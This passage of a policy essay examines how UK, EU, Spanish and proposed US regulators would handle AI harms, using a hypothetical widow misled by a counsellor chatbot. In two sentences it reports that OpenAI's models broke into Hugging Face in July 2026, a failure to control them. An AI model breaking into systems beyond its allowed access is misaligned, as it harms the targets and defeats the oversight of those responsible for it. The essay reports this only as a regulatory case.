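It did this through the AI and Digital Hub, a pilot that ran for a year from April 2024. A firm with an innovative product could ask about the rules and get a free, informal joint answer from all the regulators concerned. One regulator led the drafting, but all of them had to approve the answer.

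According to the DRCF's *Laying the foundations for cross-regulatory innovation support* (2025), the hub received 30 applications. Nine firms got full answers and 11 got partial help. The rest didn't qualify or went no further, for example because the firm stopped responding. The target was eight weeks (56 days), but accepted applications took 93 to 169 days.

The hub cost £1.27 million, or about £63,000 for each firm it helped (about £51,000 excluding the set-up phase). Staffing made up about four-fifths of the cost, so a busier service might not cost much less per answer.

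Some of the delay arose because many firms needed help to frame their questions and regulators were still writing some of the relevant guidance. Joint working added to the delay because the four regulators had different approval procedures and disagreed about how much risk to take in giving advice. If each regulator has an 80% chance of approving a draft within two weeks, independently of the others, the chance that all of them approve it in that time is 64% with two regulators and 41% with four.

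The DRCF hired the consultancy Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services to evaluate the pilot. Firms told the evaluators they understood the rules better and had saved time and money, and one made Britain a priority market after getting the hub's advice. The evaluators also thought the regulators now trusted each other more. They recommended continuing the hub on a slightly larger scale, sorting questions by topic and allowing more time for complex ones.

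This evidence is favourable but thin, because it comes from a few firms and relies heavily on what participants said. The DRCF reports no comparison with firms that asked each regulator separately, so it is unclear whether the joint answers saved time overall. The DRCF's conclusion calls the advice "timely", although all the answers missed the target.

### When no member has the power

The hub was for firms developing products, not people whom a product had already harmed. It may still have prevented some harm. One applicant said that if it hadn't received the advice, it would have launched in Britain without knowing the rules.

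But a question qualified only if it concerned at least two of the forum's members. This makes sense for a service that deals with overlaps, but a firm whose chatbot fell outside every member's powers would have been ineligible.

Suppose the widow lives in Britain and the counsellor was a free, standalone chatbot. Neither Ofcom nor the data-protection regulator has any obvious power over its advice about her tablets. The Financial Conduct Authority deals with financial firms. The competition authority could act if the chatbot's maker had misled her, but in this case the maker made no claims. Even if the four chief executives agreed that her case was serious, none of them could investigate it.

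A forum is more useful when several members have jurisdiction. In the Grok case, Ofcom and the data-protection regulator each investigated the part that its own law covered. Agencies can also avoid the volunteer's dilemma by agreeing who will go first. The hub names a lead regulator, and this could work for complaints too, as long as the lead could begin without waiting for three other regulators to sign off.

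The members can also warn ministers about gaps. According to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*, a March 2026 DRCF paper found that one AI agent can trigger duties under data-protection, competition, financial and online-safety law at the same time. Digital Watch adds that this exposes gaps in regulation designed for separate sectors. In its *Call for Input*, the DRCF asked whether consumers expect the provider, the developer or the user to be accountable when AI causes harm. The answers may improve a future law, but they don't give any member a new power.

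Australia has a similar body, DP-REG, for the regulators of digital platforms. Under its terms, it makes no decisions and does not affect its members' powers. The terms also exclude cybercrime, so a scam victim would do better to contact the country's anti-scam centre.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, gives much of the work to existing agencies. *Article 70* of the Act requires each country to name at least one "market surveillance authority". EU law already uses such bodies to check whether products on sale obey the rules, and the Act extends this system to AI. One of these authorities must also serve as the country's single point of contact.

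The European Commission's *Article 74* sets out who supervises "high-risk" AI systems, which are subject to the strictest requirements. If the AI is part of a product that already has a safety regulator, that regulator normally supervises the AI too. A bank's financial supervisor oversees AI the bank uses in its financial services. A data-protection authority or a similarly independent body supervises AI used by the police, border officials or courts.

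Bodies that protect fundamental rights have a supporting role. Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the fields they cover, including equal treatment, child protection and consumer protection. If an equality body suspects that a hiring program discriminates against women, it can ask the market surveillance authority for the maker's documents. If those aren't enough, it can ask the authority to organise a test of the program. Rights bodies had a direct right to such documents until Parliament and the governments amended the Act in 2026. They must now go through the authority, which has to obtain the documents "without undue delay", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 77*.

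The law firm CMS counts about 2,000 market surveillance authorities and 208 rights bodies across the EU (*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*). That would average 74 market surveillance authorities per country, but Ireland has named 15 and Cyprus one. CMS may be counting every existing product regulator that could have to deal with AI. Even if there are far fewer, few people would know which authority to write to, so the single contact points matter.

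Countries had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities, and most missed the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 countries had clearly named both a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which oversees the bodies that test and certify AI systems. Twelve had only partly done so, and six had named neither.

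The public list of contact points was also incomplete. It had eight entries in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), and in April three of the eight were still waiting for a final national decision, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Denmark was missing from the list, although a Danish law had named the country's contact point the previous August. A Dane with a complaint would not have learned from the Commission's list where to send it.

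### More power for the AI Office

The 2026 amendments moved some cases from national authorities to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Since 2 August, the office has had sole power to enforce the Act against two groups of AI systems, according to the Commission's *Article 75*. The first is systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose AI model, and the second is systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The first group has exceptions, including AI in regulated products and AI that banks or the police provide.

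This puts the largest AI companies under one regulator, but where a complaint goes then depends on who built the model. The AI Office handles complaints about an OpenAI chatbot that runs on OpenAI's own model. If another company rents the same model for a companion app, complaints normally go to a national authority, even though the user may see no difference between the two products.

Article 75 of the AI Act has a handover rule for cases that start with the wrong authority. A national authority can ask the AI Office to take up a suspected breach, and the office has four months to say that it will use its powers or explain why it won't. The deadline is useful, but the request must name the company and the rules it may have broken, so somebody has to investigate first. If the office declines, the national authority can't enforce the Act against that company. After an American air crash, by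 contrast, the first agency keeps the case unless another takes it over.

Other amendments changed the rules to be enforced. The EU postponed many of the high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). It also banned AI systems that create or manipulate intimate material without consent, starting on 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. Because this ban covers making an image and not only spreading it, the AI Office should be able to investigate a standalone image app, which Ofcom could not do when people misused Grok.

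### The widow's complaint in Spain

Spain set up a dedicated AI agency, the Spanish Artificial Intelligence Supervisory Agency, in 2023, before the AI Act was law. It is the country's contact point and one of its market surveillance authorities, though other agencies supervise AI in their own sectors. In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute listed Spain among the countries that had done only part of the work, because the law naming its notifying authority was still a draft.

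If the widow lived in Spain, she would at least have an obvious place to complain, but what happened next would depend on whether the counsellor was an AI.

| What the counsellor was | Who would enforce the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A person who used no AI | Nobody, because the Act wouldn't apply |
| A chatbot running on its maker's own general-purpose model | The AI Office |
| A chatbot running on another company's model | Spain's AI agency or another Spanish authority |
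| AI software that counts as a medical device | Normally the authority for medical devices |

Her right to complain is also limited. Anyone with "grounds to consider" that somebody has broken the AI Act can complain, and the authority must take the complaint into account in its work, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The authority doesn't have to solve her problem, and a contact point doesn't become responsible for the harm by receiving her complaint. She would also need some reason to believe that an AI was involved and that somebody had broken a rule in the Act, and a single piece of bad advice may not be a breach.

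### When the remit is "AI"

Spain's agency shows the main weakness of a regulator whose remit is AI. The FTC can open a file on a dishonest counsellor without knowing what wrote the messages, but an AI regulator can't be sure it has jurisdiction until it knows whether an AI wrote them. A careful official will want to settle that before spending money on the case, and the company has an incentive to dispute it.

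Suppose a single AI regulator gets 100 complaints about online counsellors. Software wrote the messages in 40 of the cases, but only 15 of the complaints make this obvious. If officials open only those 15, they turn away 85 people, including 25 whose counsellor was a chatbot. If they open all 100, they catch all 40 chatbot cases but spend some of their time on 60 human counsellors who are another agency's responsibility.

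Opening all of these cases seems better if the first step takes little work, such as ordering the company to preserve its records and say whether a person or an AI wrote the messages. But the law has to allow it. Congress let the FBI take over an air-crash investigation when a crime "may have" caused the crash. A legislature could similarly let an AI regulator begin when an AI may have been involved, and require it to hand the case on if the counsellor turned out to be human.

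This wouldn't remove the legal uncertainty about what counts as AI. The EU's definition covers a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". A modern chatbot plainly does this, but a mostly scripted one, such as Woebot, is harder to classify. Either could tell the widow to stop taking her tablets, yet perhaps only the modern chatbot would fall under the AI regulator.

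Firms made a related point about AI agents at meetings the forum held after the pilot, arguing against a "blunt, binary label (agentic/not agentic)" (DRCF, 2026). They wanted regulators to look at what a system does, how independently it acts and where people use it. Firms have an interest in flexible rules, but they are right that the label is a poor guide to danger. A program that books restaurants by itself may be much less dangerous than a chatbot that only talks.

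An AI regulator also wouldn't necessarily have power over every harm that an AI causes. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people soon knew that an AI had done it and whose it was. It was still unclear whether the AI Act covered the case, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

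### What a specialist body could add

The best argument for a dedicated regulator is that few people understand these systems well enough to investigate them. The AI Act requires national authorities to have enough permanent staff who understand AI, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and safety in depth. If each of Ireland's 15 authorities hired three AI specialists, the country would need 45. The AI Office's whole AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to the same newspaper report. Small countries would probably do better to put their specialists in one place. Ireland planned to set up a national AI office to coordinate its 15 authorities.

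CMS thinks a single AI regulator would be simpler but isn't possible, because AI is used in every sector. That can't be the whole explanation, since personal data is also used in every sector and most EU countries have a single data-protection authority. A better reason is that a data-protection authority mostly asks the same kind of question in every sector, about how an organisation handles personal information. A full AI regulator would need more than technical knowledge of AI, because it would have to judge whether a medical chatbot gives safe advice, whether a bank's software is fair and whether a machine might injure someone.

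Specialists can also help without having jurisdiction. The AI Act's testing rule works somewhat like this, since the equality body can ask another authority to run a test and use the results under its own law. If American agencies could do the same, a state medical board could investigate a chatbot posing as a psychiatrist while technical staff at another agency measured how often it claimed to have a licence. The board would keep the case even if the tests were inconclusive.

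A specialist regulator could also take the cases that no other agency owns, which would help the widow more than pooled expertise. Creating the regulator wouldn't be enough, because the law would also have to make it responsible for any harm that no other agency accepts within a set period, perhaps 30 days, and give it enough power to investigate. The EU hasn't done this. Its AI authorities enforce the AI Act, and they don't become responsible for a harm that breaks no rule in the Act just because other agencies have declined it.

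Requiring the new regulator to take cases that other agencies reject would give those agencies less reason to accept difficult ones. The regulator might end up with many disputes that were expensive, legally doubtful or both. It could reduce this problem by publishing which agency had declined each case and why, or by sending a case back if an agency clearly had jurisdiction.

A single institution can have internal gaps too. The European Commission has designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, so different teams at the Commission now enforce that law and the AI Act against the product. The researcher Lena-Maria Böswald argues that the Digital Services Act should deal mainly with risks from ChatGPT's design and use, and the AI Act with the underlying model. In Uuk's summary, Böswald sees the main remaining gap as institutional and wants the two teams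 to connect their risk assessments. That should be easier than coordinating agencies in separate governments, since both teams answer to the same commissioners, but someone still has to decide which team looks at a complaint first.

### A safety board in the Commerce Department

Some members of the US Congress want to put a regulator for advanced AI in the Commerce Department. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced one such bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

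A board like this would clearly be interested in the Hugging Face break-in, which involved one of the largest AI companies and a failure to control its models. It might have a much smaller role in the other harms. The man who called the retired teacher could have used a cheap voice-cloning tool or no AI at all. The widow's counsellor might have run on a small, old model that a regulator of advanced AI would not supervise. Civil penalties also normally go to the government, so a penalty would not get either victim's money back.

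If a leading company's general assistant told the widow to stop taking her tablets, the board's power to act would depend on which risks Congress had assigned to it. Her case would stay with the FTC, the FDA and the states if the board covered only disasters, such as large cyberattacks. The board could take the case if Congress included injuries to individual users, but it would need a way to receive complaints, staff who understood medicine and an agreement with the FDA about which agency acts first.
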